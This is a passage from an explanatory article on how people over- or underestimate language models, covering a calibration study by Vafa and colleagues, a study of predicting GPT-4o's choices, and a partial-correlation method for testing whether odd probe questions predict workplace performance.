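Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the probability people assign to a correct answer. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the score depends on people doubting the model when it is wrong. Setting $\alpha = 1$ suits somebody who uses the model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, and $\alpha = 99$ suits somebody who wants to be 99% sure it is right. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

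| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score when the user needed to be 50% sure and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people expect too much of them.

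The reversal in the table is very small. GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at 90%, and at 99% it trailed the much weaker Alpaca by only 0.013. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. For both models, the scores imply that people would give a wrong answer a little over a 60% chance of being right. The evidence is stronger that people were overconfident about every model's mistakes. BERT predicted the beliefs used in this calculation, so its errors could affect the comparison.

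A likely reason for such misjudgements is that people expect a model to be like a person. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems when it acted for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment was about choices, not ability, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

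When a person fails an easy question, we can usually expect them to fail harder ones. This inference is weaker for language models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on FrontierMath Tier 4 than on the everyday questions in SimpleBench. Someone who saw only one of these results would either underestimate the model at mathematics or trust it too much with everyday questions.

### Does failing a probe predict failure at work?

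The studies of letter counts, altered riddles and the car wash question didn't test whether the models that failed also did worse at practical work, so they provide little direct evidence that such prompts predict failures there.

A simple comparison could easily mislead. Better models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on odd questions and scores on office work would probably rise together even if the two had nothing specific in common. Researchers can allow for this by calculating a partial correlation, which removes the part that general ability explains:

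$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{pw} - r_{pg}\, r_{wg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pg}^2)(1 - r_{wg}^2)}}$$

The three correlations on the right are between the probe and the work ($r_{pw}$), the probe and general ability ($r_{pg}$), and the work and general ability ($r_{wg}$). Suppose the probe has a seemingly impressive correlation of 0.6 with the work, and both have a correlation of 0.75 with general ability. The partial correlation is then only about 0.09, so the probe adds almost nothing to the prediction from a general benchmark.

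Until somebody makes such a comparison, the best guide is whether the practical task requires the same ability as the probe. Few jobs depend on counting letters. Some work with puzzles, codes or strict character limits does, but a program can do the counting. Missing an unstated condition is more worrying, because customers and colleagues often leave things out. An assistant that sends a courier for a document the owner must collect in person makes the same mistake as one that recommends walking to the car wash.

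Even then, a company can test a model on the actual work. If it wants to use the model to arrange deliveries, it could take a hundred of its own orders, add an unstated obstacle to half of them, and count how often the model identifies the obstacle and how often it reports a problem with an order that has none.
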